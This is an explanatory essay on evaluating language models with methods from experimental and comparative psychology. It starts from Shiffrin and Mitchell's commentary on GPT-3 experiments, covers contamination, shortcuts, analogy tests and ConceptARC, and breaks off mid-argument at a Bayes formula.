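# Shiffrin and Mitchell's call for an experimental psychology of AI models

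## The commentary and the GPT-3 experiments behind it

*Probing the psychology of AI models* (2023) is a short commentary in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) by the psychologist Richard Shiffrin and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Shiffrin, a professor at Indiana University, is known for theories of attention and memory, in particular the model of human memory he proposed with Richard Atkinson in 1968. Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, works on analogical reasoning and complex systems. Their commentary accompanies and responds to a study in the same journal, *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2023), in which Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz of the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics ran psychology experiments on the AI model GPT-3.

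A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers often train it further to follow instructions. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on hundreds of billions of words of web text and books. Researchers usually measure such systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items usually scored by the share of correct answers. By early 2023, GPT-3 and similar models scored close to or above the human level on many benchmarks. Shiffrin and Mitchell wrote that how the models reached this level, and why they sometimes failed in odd ways, was "mysterious, even to the researchers who created them".

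### Twelve vignettes

Binz and Schulz proposed treating GPT-3 as a participant in a psychology experiment. They argued that benchmark scores were becoming less informative because the newest models already exceeded human performance on most standard tasks. A score also shows only whether a model solves a task, whereas psychologists design experiments to distinguish between different ways of solving it.

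Binz and Schulz took twelve vignettes, short written scenarios that end in a question, from the psychological literature. They entered them into "Davinci", the largest version of GPT-3, and recorded its answers at a setting that made the output deterministic. They scored each answer as correct or incorrect, and also as human-like if it was either correct or a mistake that people commonly make. Where a vignette had only two options, the right one and the usual human error, they added a third that people would be unlikely to choose. The preprint, *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022), goes through all twelve.

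| Vignette | The question | GPT-3's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Linda | Is an outspoken, politically active woman more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller and a feminist? | Wrong, like most people: the second |
| Cabs | How likely is it that the cab in an accident had a certain colour, given how common each colour is? | Roughly correct; people tend to ignore how common the colours are |
| Hospitals | Does a small or a large hospital have more days on which over 60% of newborns are boys? | Wrong, like most people: about equal (small samples vary more, so it is the small one) |
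| Late for school | Which question best reveals why a boy is late again, given his past reasons? | Correct in both versions |
| Medical test | Which test best tells two illnesses apart? | Wrong, like most people |
| Wason cards | Which cards must one turn over to test a rule? | Correct; most people are wrong |
| Cognitive Reflection Test (three vignettes) | Short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | Wrong on all three: the tempting answer |
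| "Blickets" | Which of two objects switches on a machine? | Correct |
| Allergy | Which of three objects should one remove to prevent a reaction? | Correct |
| Four pills | Could a man who took a deadly pill and a harmless one still have died without the deadly one? | Correct |

That makes six correct answers and six errors that people also make. One error is judging a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In one of the reflection puzzles, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. If the ball costs *x*, then *x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10, so the ball costs five cents, but GPT-3 answered ten.

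Binz and Schulz counted all twelve of GPT-3's answers as human-like. This count is generous because they labeled every correct answer human-like, including GPT-3's answers to the cab and card problems, which people commonly get wrong. The count therefore does not show that GPT-3 answered as a typical person would.

Shiffrin and Mitchell work through the example of the card problem devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. The task is to identify which cards one must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. The A might have an odd number on its other side and the 7 might have a vowel, so one must turn over both. The K and the 4 satisfy the rule whatever is on the other side. Most people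 choose A and 4, but GPT-3 correctly answered A and 7.

Binz and Schulz then listed the same cards in the order 4, 7, A, K, and GPT-3 answered A and K. The order doesn't affect the logic, so a system that had worked out what would break the rule should have given the same answer as before. A and K is also not the mistake people usually make. Shiffrin and Mitchell observe that context influences people too, "but perhaps not in the same ways".

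Other small changes had similar effects. The cab vignette states that 15% of the cabs are blue and 85% are green, but GPT-3 answered 20% when asked how likely it was that the cab was black. It still answered that the ball cost ten cents when the problem said, nonsensically, that the bat cost $1.00 more than the bat. When Binz and Schulz retold the pill problem with machines in place of deaths, GPT-3 got some of the questions wrong and contradicted itself in its explanations.

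A likely reason is contamination, meaning that test items or their answers were in the model's training data. These are some of the most famous problems in psychology. In the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence from a psychologist’s point of view* (2023), a press release about the study, Binz suggested that on the Linda problem GPT-3 "may happen to know what people typically reply". Shiffrin and Mitchell repeat the caveat and note that the well-known studies include the typical wrong answers along with the right ones. Remembered text could therefore explain GPT-3's human-like errors as easily as its successes, so the six-six split does not show whether the model was recalling or reasoning.

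### Four procedurally generated tasks

To avoid contamination, Binz and Schulz turned to four procedurally generated tasks. A program writes the items in these tasks, so the exact items are unlikely to be in the training data.

In the simplest experiment, GPT-3 chose between two hypothetical gambles, with the payoffs and probabilities written out, in over 13,000 problems from an existing dataset. Performance was measured by regret, the expected payoff of the better gamble minus that of the chosen one, so lower is better. Davinci did better than chance but worse than people, and the three smaller GPT-3 models did no better than chance.

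The same format let them look for six biases that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had identified in human choices. Each bias shows up as a difference between the answers to two carefully matched problems. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of picking a given option in the two problems, the comparison is the log-odds ratio

log [*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] − log [*p*₂ / (1 − *p*₂)],

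with a positive value marking the human-like bias. GPT-3 showed three of the six. It favoured sure outcomes over risky ones with slightly higher expected value, it gave more weight to the gap between 1% and 2% than to the gap between 41% and 42%, and its choices shifted when the wording changed from gains to losses. It did not show the other three, one of which is the human tendency to treat $10 versus $20 as a bigger difference than $110 versus $120. Binz and Schulz describe all their generated prompts as certain to be absent from the training data. For the bias test that assurance looks too strong, because it replicated an analysis from one of the best-known lines of work in psychology.

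The horizon task tests when a player sticks with an option that has paid well and when it tries one that might pay better. GPT-3 played a series of games in an imaginary casino, each with two options whose payouts were noisy. The experimenters dictated the first four choices, so that the player saw either two payouts from each option or three from one and one from the other. The player then had either one or six free choices, and was told which. Trying the less familiar option makes sense with six choices left, because the player can use what it learns in later choices, but not when only one is left. Psychologists call choosing an option in order to learn about it *directed exploration*. They distinguish it from *random exploration*, in which noise in the player's choices sometimes leads it to pick the option that has paid less.

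Binz and Schulz separated the two by fitting a logistic regression to the first free choice. For the games with unequal information it has the form

P(less familiar option) = σ(*w*₁Δ + *w*₂*h* + *w*₃Δ*h* + *b*).

Here Δ is the mean payout of the less familiar option minus that of the more familiar one, *h* is 1 in long games and 0 in short ones, *b* is a constant, and σ turns the sum into a probability. Directed exploration makes *w*₂ positive, as it is in people. GPT-3's estimated *w*₂ was −0.15 ± 0.27, indistinguishable from zero (*p* = .58). Its choices were partly random, but no more so in long games than in short ones, so it did not use the information about how many choices remained.

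GPT-3 still did better than people, with a mean regret of 2.72 against 3.24. In long games, GPT-3 started with lower regret, but people improved more within each game and ended about level with it. People seem to have given up reward early to gather information, then had too few choices left to make up the loss. GPT-3 ranks above the human participants on regret alone, and the score doesn't show that it lacks one of their strategies, which makes this result the study's best case for running experiments rather than relying on scores.

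In the two-step task, the player picks a spaceship bound for planet X or planet Y. It reaches the chosen planet with probability 0.7 and the other one with probability 0.3. On arrival, the player trades with one of two aliens and may receive treasure. Suppose the player picks the ship to X but lands on Y and finds treasure there. Someone who repeats whatever was rewarded ("model-free" learning) will take the ship to X again. Someone who keeps track of how the ships behave ("model-based" learning) will switch, because the ship to Y is more likely to reach Y. People mix the two. Over 200 runs of 20 rounds each, GPT-3 became less likely to repeat its choice after finding treasure on an unintended planet (*p* < .001) and more likely to repeat it after finding none there (*p* = .023). Both shifts fit model-based learning. With a new story about a musician on a magic carpet and the same probabilities,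 the first shift remained but the second was no longer significant (*p* = .30).

The causal task draws on the difference between seeing and doing. The player reads about 20 wine casks in which substances A, B and C are present or absent, and learns how the substances are related. Then comes a question about 20 new casks: how many will contain C, if someone has put B in, or if B just turned up there? Suppose A produces both B and C. Finding B is then a sign that A is present, and so that C is too, but adding B by hand tells one nothing about C. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where do(B) means setting B from outside,

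P(C | do(B)) = P(C), but P(C | B) ≠ P(C).

Suppose instead that B causes A and A causes C. C is then equally likely whether we set B to a value or observe it at that value, so P(C | do(B)) = P(C | B).

GPT-3 appeared to do fairly well with the common-cause story. Its predictions about adding B were correct, and it predicted more C when B was found, though it failed to predict less C when B was absent. It gave exactly the same predictions for the chain story, where they were wrong. The chain story served as a control condition, which changes one factor in an experiment to rule out another explanation. Binz and Schulz concluded that the earlier successes were probably accidental, since GPT-3 had evidently not used the causal information it was given.

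To check whether the wording of the prompts was driving the results, Binz and Schulz also repeated three of the four tasks (all but the causal one) with variations. On a sample of 2,500 gambles, GPT-3 still beat chance under ten of twelve wordings. In the horizon task, it beat people under eleven of twelve and showed no directed exploration under any. But replacing the casino story with one about investment pushed it further towards the familiar option with some labels. This left Binz and Schulz unsure whether to treat GPT-3 as one participant or many, given that its training text came from many writers.

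### The argument of the commentary

Shiffrin and Mitchell take up this study with approval and one large reservation. Put as premises, their argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems that match people on a benchmark have rarely gone on to match them more broadly. Many popular benchmarks contain accidental correlations that let a system be right for the wrong reasons, and accuracy does not necessarily predict how well a system copes with new cases.
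2. Experiments from cognitive psychology might do what scores cannot, and bring out the mechanisms (the internal processes) by which an LLM arrives at its answers.
3. Answers that resemble people's do not establish that the mechanisms are the same. GPT-3 has no working memory, and it probably does not use the explicit reasoning that some people use on problems like the card task.
4. Binz and Schulz's results did not explain why GPT-3 got some problems right and others wrong.

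The approach is promising, but its value still has to be established. Shiffrin and Mitchell write that there could be a "sea change" in how people evaluate and understand AI systems if someone shows that such experiments produce deep understanding of LLMs. They call the GPT-3 study a first step towards showing this, but acknowledge that it may be hard. Behavioural scientists have run experiments of this kind on people for over a hundred years and "still have a long way to go" in explaining how people do the tasks. An LLM is a more convenient subject, since one can give it 13,000 gambles and then start again with different wording, but collecting more answers does not by itself explain how the model produces them.

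The claim about working memory is the most contestable of the four premises, and its strength depends on what the term means. Malmberg, Raaijmakers and Shiffrin (2019), in the opening article of the journal issue *Recognizing Five Decades of Cumulative Progress in Understanding Human Memory*, explain how Atkinson and Shiffrin used it. Short-term memory is a temporary store, while long-term memory is relatively permanent. Short-term memory is called "working" memory because active control processes operate there, such as rehearsing an item to keep it available. A person who tries out one card, considers what it would reveal and moves on to the next is using working memory in this sense. GPT-3 has no separate component of this kind, but it did have a record of recent events in the multi-round tasks, because Binz and Schulz added each choice and its outcome to the prompt. That record is a store,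 however, and the theory emphasizes the control processes.

Shiffrin and Mitchell themselves soften the contrast between people and LLMs. When a person reads a problem, what enters working memory comes first from long-term memory. Malmberg and colleagues give the example of the word "cow", which brings up what the reader already knows about cows. People accumulate experiences and LLMs accumulate text, and perhaps both draw on the correlations in what they have taken in. Shiffrin and Mitchell therefore leave open the possibility that some of the resemblance between GPT-3's answers and people's is real. The premise is best read as a warning about an inference, not as a finding that the mechanisms differ.

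The complaint in the fourth premise is partly fair. Binz and Schulz aimed to "demystify how GPT-3 solves different tasks", but nothing in the study explains why the model got the cab problem right and the hospital problem wrong, or why moving the cards changed its answer. The generated tasks were more informative. They showed that GPT-3's low regret in the casino did not come from directed exploration, and that its correct causal predictions did not come from the causal information it had read. Accuracy scores alone could not have shown this, but the findings mostly rule out strategies and don't identify the process inside the network that produced the answers. The only explanation Binz and Schulz offer for the failures is that GPT-3 learned passively from text, while people learn by acting on the world. Their experiments could not test this explanation because every model they used had learned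 from text in the same passive way.

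## What right and wrong answers show about an ability

GPT-3 solved the card problem but failed it when the cards changed places, so its first answer was weaker evidence of ability than it seemed. Psychologists distinguish performance, what a system does on a given task, from competence, the underlying ability, which the task may hide. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) give the example of infants aged six to nine months, who cannot yet talk but look towards an object when someone names it, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand.

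How far a correct answer should raise confidence in an ability A depends on how often systems without A also get it right. In terms of odds,

odds(A | correct) = odds(A) × P(correct | A) / P(correct | not A).

A system without A can still answer correctly by remembering the answer or picking up on a lucky cue. This raises the denominator of the last fraction, so a right answer is weaker evidence of A. For a wrong answer, the fraction is P(wrong | A) / P(wrong | not A). If systems that have A often fail for unrelated reasons, this fraction stays close to 1, and the error is only weak evidence that a system lacks A.

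### Success without the ability

Contamination is the most familiar way for a model to succeed without the ability being tested. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) checked for it by giving nine models the first 40% of well-known riddles and asking them to continue word for word. Individual models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost verbatim.

The same team then removed the trick from each riddle by changing a few words. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the horse's name. In the altered copy he leaves on Monday, which needs no explanation. The nine models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the copies. A hundred people showed the reverse pattern, averaging 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the copies. The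 better the models remembered a riddle, the more likely they were to solve it and the less likely they were to solve its copy. The models answered without the extended reasoning that current models can do first, so these scores are probably not the best that 2026 models can achieve.

A shortcut is an unintended cue that lets a system answer correctly without the ability being tested. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) noticed a possible shortcut in a set of 18 story analogies. The solver has to decide which of two stories has the same causal structure as a third. The sentences of the right story often matched those of the third story one by one, while those of the wrong story mostly did not. When Lewis and Mitchell rewrote the right stories to remove the match, GPT-4 fell from 31 correct out of 36 to 26, and people fell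 from 78% to 70%. With so few stories, they could not tell whether GPT-4 depended on the cue more than people did.

Both problems threaten construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the general ability its designers say it measures. Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a 2025 lecture, gives the example of a benchmark for analogical reasoning. The benchmark has construct validity to the extent that a good score on it predicts good analogical reasoning elsewhere.

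### Analogies in unfamiliar alphabets

Analogy became the main test case. If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* change to? Most people answer *i j k m*. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 outscored the average of 57 undergraduates on most kinds of letter-string problem, and concluded that it had acquired an ability to reason by analogy. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might be reproducing its training data, and proposed using made-up alphabets to check.

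Lewis and Mitchell did this systematically. They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced it with a list of symbols, and printed the new alphabet above each problem. A solver who grasps "replace the last letter with the next one" should be able to apply it in any alphabet. They tested 263 people, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did much worse as the alphabet became stranger, and worst with symbols. The contrast was weaker on harder problems. When the second string also differed in another way, such as running backwards, people got only 36% right and GPT-3 33%.

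They also altered Webb, Holyoak and Lu's number puzzles, in which the solver fills the empty cell of a three-by-three grid. Moving the empty cell away from the bottom right corner cut GPT-4's accuracy from 81% to 48%, though it correctly said where the empty cell was in all nine tries. People's accuracy went from 72% to 77%. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to GPT-4, so its weakness was specific to certain changes to the puzzles.

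Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that shuffled alphabets also test counting. They argued that a solver has to locate two letters in a list to see how far apart they are, and that language models count badly. They gave the problems to GPT-4 alone, which got 21.7% right, and to a version that could write and run code, whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of people (*p* = .92). When told not to use code, the second version got only 22.5% right, so the improvement depended on the code. When GPT-4 had to say how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, it was right 10.8% of the time for distances of up to two places.

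In the preprint of the reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) ruled out one easy explanation by making a new shuffled alphabet, on which GPT-4 with code did just as well. The code did not help with every kind of problem. GPT-4 got 70 of 120 problems right, but none of the 20 that required repairing a sequence with one wrong letter, and 6 of the 20 that required sorting. Many of these errors followed a cruder rule that also fitted the example, such as swapping the second and fourth letters instead of sorting, and people make errors of this kind too.

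Lewis and Mitchell reject the premise about counting, since a solver can see which letter comes after *b* in a shuffled alphabet without knowing that *b* is the sixth letter. In their checks, GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly, and it named the previous one correctly 97% of the time even where the order had changed. They add that the code turned the strings into numbers, so GPT-4 was solving a much more familiar problem (5 6 7 8 becomes 5 6 7 9). Webb and colleagues answer that people also solve unfamiliar problems by restating them in familiar terms.

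The two sets of measurements are compatible, although they come from different versions of GPT-4. Naming the letter after *d* is a different task from recognising how *d* and *e* are related. An analogy requires both, since the solver has to notice the change before applying it. GPT-4 could apply a relation in an unfamiliar alphabet but apparently had trouble noticing one. More scores will not settle whether noticing the relation is part of analogical reasoning or a separate task, because that depends on what the test is supposed to measure.

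Lewis and Mitchell showed that three models released by 2023, given simple prompts and no step-by-step reasoning, did not carry their high scores in the ordinary alphabet over to new alphabets. Webb and colleagues showed that failure in the new alphabets did not rule out the ability in a system with a tool for locating letters. Neither result supports a conclusion about language models in general. A University of Amsterdam press release, *Why GPT can't think like humans* (2025), went further than the data when it quoted Lewis and Mitchell as saying that GPT models often rely on "superficial patterns rather than deep comprehension".

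Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, including Mitchell, tested the counting explanation separately in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2026). They gave five simple analogies in each of three alphabets to 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine and four models from 2024.

| Average correct | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
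| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Three of the four models matched or beat the children in the Latin alphabet, but all four did worse than them with symbols. The researchers then asked the models to name the letters one or two places before or after a given one. Llama struggled with symbols here too, which fits the counting explanation. Claude did about equally well on this task in all three alphabets, even though its analogies got worse. Trouble finding neighbouring letters therefore cannot explain Claude's decline, but trouble recognising the relation between two given letters still could.

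Difficulty with counting has since become a less plausible explanation for wrong answers. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a letter-counting test of six recent models, which got 80.3% right without reasoning and 99.3% with it. Reasoning models also seem to have less trouble with unfamiliar material. In *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (2025), OpenAI's o1 solved 88% of a sample of grid puzzles when the numbers had a range of 10 and 86% when the range was 1,000, though its accuracy on the arithmetic rules fell from 80% to 68%.

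### The rules that models state

A model's explanation of its answer might show whether it used a shortcut. Mitchell's group tried this with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a transformation and the solver applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle is based on a simple concept such as "inside and outside". Mitchell's 2023 paper *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* still found a large gap between GPT-4 and people. By 2025, the gap in accuracy had closed for the best model, as Beger, Yi and colleagues reported in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. Given Python and the grids written as digits, one for each colour, OpenAI's o3 solved 76% of 480 tasks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 60% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 55%. People, who saw the grids as pictures, solved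 73%.

The solvers also had to state their rule, and the researchers judged whether it was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong. In one task the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colours that occurred least often, sort their code numbers and take the second smallest. This happened to give the right colour, but the code numbers were arbitrary, so the rule could fail on other grids.

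According to Mitchell's lecture, the models stated the intended rule for about 70% of their correct answers, and people did so for about 90%. In the detailed results, about 27% of correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or wrong rule, against 19% for Claude and 7% for people. But the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. If the 7% is a share of all correct answers, people clearly stated the intended rule for only about 74% of their correct answers, and the 90% figure leaves out the unclear ones (74/81 ≈ 91%). People were probably still ahead, since there is no obvious reason why most of their unclear rules would be unintended ones. People also never saw the code numbers, so the numbers could not have misled them. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested people on the digits.

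Beger and colleagues argue that a model's stated rule is a reasonable guide to how it got its answer, because the rule matched the grid the model produced in 92% to 98% of the cases they could judge. But the cases that matter most are those where the model gives the right answer and states an unintended rule. There, a match cannot show which rule the model used, because the intended rule would have produced the same grid. A match on a wrong grid is stronger evidence, because few rules lead to the same mistake. The stated rules also varied between runs. When the researchers ran 48 test cases three times, a model's rule fell into the same category every time in only 54% to 56% of the cases they could compare.

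Giving the model more grids on which the rival rules disagree would be more informative. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026) came close to this with a program that generated 1,600 new tasks, each with ten test grids. The original tasks have been public since 2023, so using new ones also reduces the risk that a model saw them in training. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the tasks. If Qwen had had an independent 63% chance on each grid, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of tasks (0.63¹⁰ ≈ 0.01). A share well above 1% would suggest that it had a dependable rule for some tasks and a rough one for others. The team tested only models whose weights anyone can download, so the strongest systems of 2026 may do better.

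Mondorf and colleagues also looked inside the models. Tasks with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced similar internal activity, even when they belonged to different concepts. This similarity does not show that the models use the information. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes a more direct method, applied to letter strings and other problems. The researchers copied activity from one prompt into another and measured how the answer changed. This can show that a component affects the answer, which a model's own account of its rule cannot. An earlier paper, *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that reasoning in neural networks depends on symbolic mechanisms that emerge within them. If that is right, odd errors on a test do not mean that a model lacks abstract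 rules altogether.

### Ability without success

Hu and Frank study the opposite mistake of concluding from a failure that the ability is missing. They attribute these misleading failures to auxiliary task demands, which are challenges unrelated to the ability being tested. A child may fail a reasoning test because the question is confusing, and a language model may fail for similar reasons.

They compared harder and easier ways of testing the same ability in 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For grammar, the harder method was to ask a model which of two sentences was more correct, "Rachelle had bought that chair" or "Rachelle had bought that chairs". The easier method was to check which sentence the model gave a higher probability, without asking it anything. For number puzzles, the harder method was to have the model write out the answer, and the easier one was to take the option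 it gave the highest probability from a list. They measured the gap as a log-odds ratio, as Binz and Schulz did for GPT-3's biases, but calculated it from the shares of correct answers under the two methods. Models generally did better with the easier method, and the gap was larger in smaller models. The link with size was statistically significant for grammar, number puzzles and predicting the last word of a passage, but not for trick questions like the bat and ball. In a model tested at ten points during training, the abilities also appeared earlier with the easier method.

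Part of the gap in the number puzzles may come from guessing, because a model can pick the right option by luck but will rarely write it by luck. The grammar result doesn't have this problem, because both methods offer two sentences and guessing gives 50% on either. The trick questions show that an easier test can also overstate a model's ability. Some small models scored the correct answer slightly higher than the tempting one, but scored other answers higher than both. A test with only those two options would mark these models correct for an answer they would not otherwise have given.

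ConceptARC is a larger example. When Beger and colleagues showed the models pictures instead of digits, accuracy fell to 29% for o3, 7% for Claude and 6% for Gemini, even with Python. But the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, 40% of the time for o3, 14% for Claude and 24% for Gemini. They often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place. Accuracy therefore understated how often they had found the rule, though they still found it much less often than they did with digits. On the digit version without Python, Claude's score rose from 60% to 73%, level with people, once the researchers accepted correct grids in the wrong format.

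### What new proofs add

Mathematics now provides successes that are much harder to attribute to contamination or shortcuts. The Decoder (May 2026), in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...", reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a 1946 claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Contamination cannot explain this, because no disproof existed when the model was trained. The model did learn mathematical techniques from its training data, as mathematicians do from their education. A shortcut does not explain the result either, because a proof has to hold at every step and cannot be right by coincidence.

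The remaining suspicion about some results is that blind search produced them. In "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample" (July 2026), Terence Tao considered this possibility for an algebra counterexample found with the AI model Fable, and judged it highly unlikely that brute force had produced it. In the odds formula, P(correct | not A) is close to zero in such cases. So the claim that language models only retrieve and recombine familiar answers is false in general, even if it was true of GPT-3 on the shuffled-alphabet problems.

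But A here is the ability to solve hard mathematical problems, and a proof does not show how far that ability extends to other tasks. It also doesn't show how often the model succeeds, since the model may have failed at many other problems. Models have been strong in mathematics but surprisingly weak at simpler tasks before. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) notes that o1 ranked with the top 500 students in the United States on an olympiad qualifier, while tasks as simple as counting the characters in a word still confused the most advanced models of the time. Models have become much better at counting since then, but in June 2026, a month after the news about Erdős's conjecture, Fascendini and colleagues reported that leading models still saw tricks in riddles that had none.

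## When human-like behaviour is evidence of human-like thinking

A system can do a task without doing it the way people do. A pocket calculator multiplies reliably, but nobody infers from its answers that it carries digits as a schoolchild does. People are more likely to infer that a language model thinks as they do, because it answers in fluent sentences and sometimes makes the same mistakes as people. Anthropomorphism means attributing human thoughts, feelings or abilities to something non-human without sufficient evidence.

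Calling a model human-like can mean that it gives the same answers as people, makes the same errors, or uses the same mechanism. Right answers reveal little about the mechanism, because any method that works will produce them. Some agreement also arises by chance. If a model and a person each get 80% of a set of questions right, and their errors are unrelated, they will still both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the questions. Only agreement above that level suggests they find the same questions hard. Shared errors are more informative, since there are usually many ways to be wrong, but a model can also learn an error from text, as GPT-3 may have done with the Linda problem.

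### Clever Hans and the pigeons

Comparative psychology, the experimental study of cognition in non-human animals, has faced this problem for over a century. Its standard cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which the questioner did not, and also tried blocking the horse's view of the questioner. Neither change should have mattered to a horse that could calculate, but Hans did well only when he could see someone who knew the answer. Questioners made slight movements when the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped tapping when he saw them. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) points out that his owner gave these cues unconsciously. More correct answers under the original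 conditions would not have revealed the cues, because a horse that followed them would have tapped the same number as a horse that could calculate.

The same paper describes a similar failure in image recognition. Neural networks sometimes identify common objects more accurately than people do, but their accuracy drops sharply on images with changes too small for a person to see. The networks rely mostly on superficial features such as texture.

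In *Position*, Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should evaluate LLMs using five principles from the study of animal cognition. Their case study, which also appears in the workshop paper *Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations*, is transitive inference, such as concluding that A is taller than C because A is taller than B and B is taller than C.

Experiments on pigeons show how misleading success at this task can be. In 1991 Lorenzo von Fersen and colleagues rewarded pigeons for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. When the pigeons then saw B and D together for the first time, they preferred B, as if they had deduced the order. The researchers proposed a simpler explanation, in which each symbol takes on some of the value of the rewarded symbol next to it:

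V(B) = R(B) + *a*V(A), V(C) = R(C) + *a*V(B), and so on.

Here V is a symbol's total value, R is the value it gains from its own rewards, and *a* is the fraction that carries over. Suppose R is 1 for A, which always brings a reward, and 0.5 for B, C and D, which bring one only in some pairs. If *a* is 0.2, B is worth 0.70, C 0.64 and D about 0.63. A pigeon that picks the more valuable symbol will choose B over D without combining two relations.

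A language model has other ways to pass such a test without inference. If the question is whether an elephant is bigger than a mouse, the model can ignore the premises and answer from its training data. Using made-up names would prevent this, and shuffling the premises would show whether the model depends on their order.

Careful controls do not always favour the simpler explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, kea, a large parrot species, solve problems using a general form of statistical inference.

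### The alien comparison

Several researchers have compared LLMs to aliens, partly to discourage anthropomorphism. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023), Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer quoted the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who compared the arrival of LLMs to that of a space alien that could communicate in an eerily human way. Mitchell and Krakauer called for a science of intelligence broad enough to cover different modes of understanding.

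In *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models* (2023), the developmental psychologist Michael Frank suggests evaluating these models with methods used to study children. In a passage that Mitchell quotes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Frank imagines scientists meeting an alien and asking whether it shares our concepts, understands other minds and can reason about cause and effect. Developmental psychologists already have methods for answering these questions because they have long asked them about children, whom Frank calls "another kind of alien intelligence".

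An important difference between an LLM and an alien is that the LLM has learned from human writing. If an alien shared our errors of judgement, we would have reason to suspect that its mind worked somewhat like ours, but an LLM may have absorbed those errors from people's text. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* describes a likely example, in which GPT judged people's character from their faces much as humans do. The researchers think the model most likely learned this from language, since people who judge by faces also write descriptions of others. They could not rule out that its training data included faces labelled with character judgements.

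Mahzarin Banaji and Steven Lehr take human-like patterns in AI models as a sign of more than imitation. In the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025), they describe an experiment in which GPT wrote an essay about Vladimir Putin and its stated attitude towards him then shifted towards the essay's position. The shift was much larger when the experiment presented the essay as GPT's free choice. Lehr concludes that the models are "not just parroting answers" but picking up less rational aspects of human psychology.

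The difference between the two conditions is better evidence than a single human-like answer, because a model could not produce it by repeating one memorised reply. A model could still learn the pattern from people, who often write in defence of positions they have chosen. Psychologists commonly attribute the effect in people to the discomfort of acting against one's own views, but the experiment does not show that anything similar causes it in GPT.

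### Errors predicted from training

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) based their predictions on how language models are trained rather than on people. Shiffrin edited their paper, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, for PNAS. "Autoregression" here means predicting the next word from the words before it. The researchers reasoned that a system trained to do this on internet text should do better when the right answer is probable text and when the task is common online, even if neither ought to matter. They expected the probability of the input to matter less often.

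Their argument uses Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

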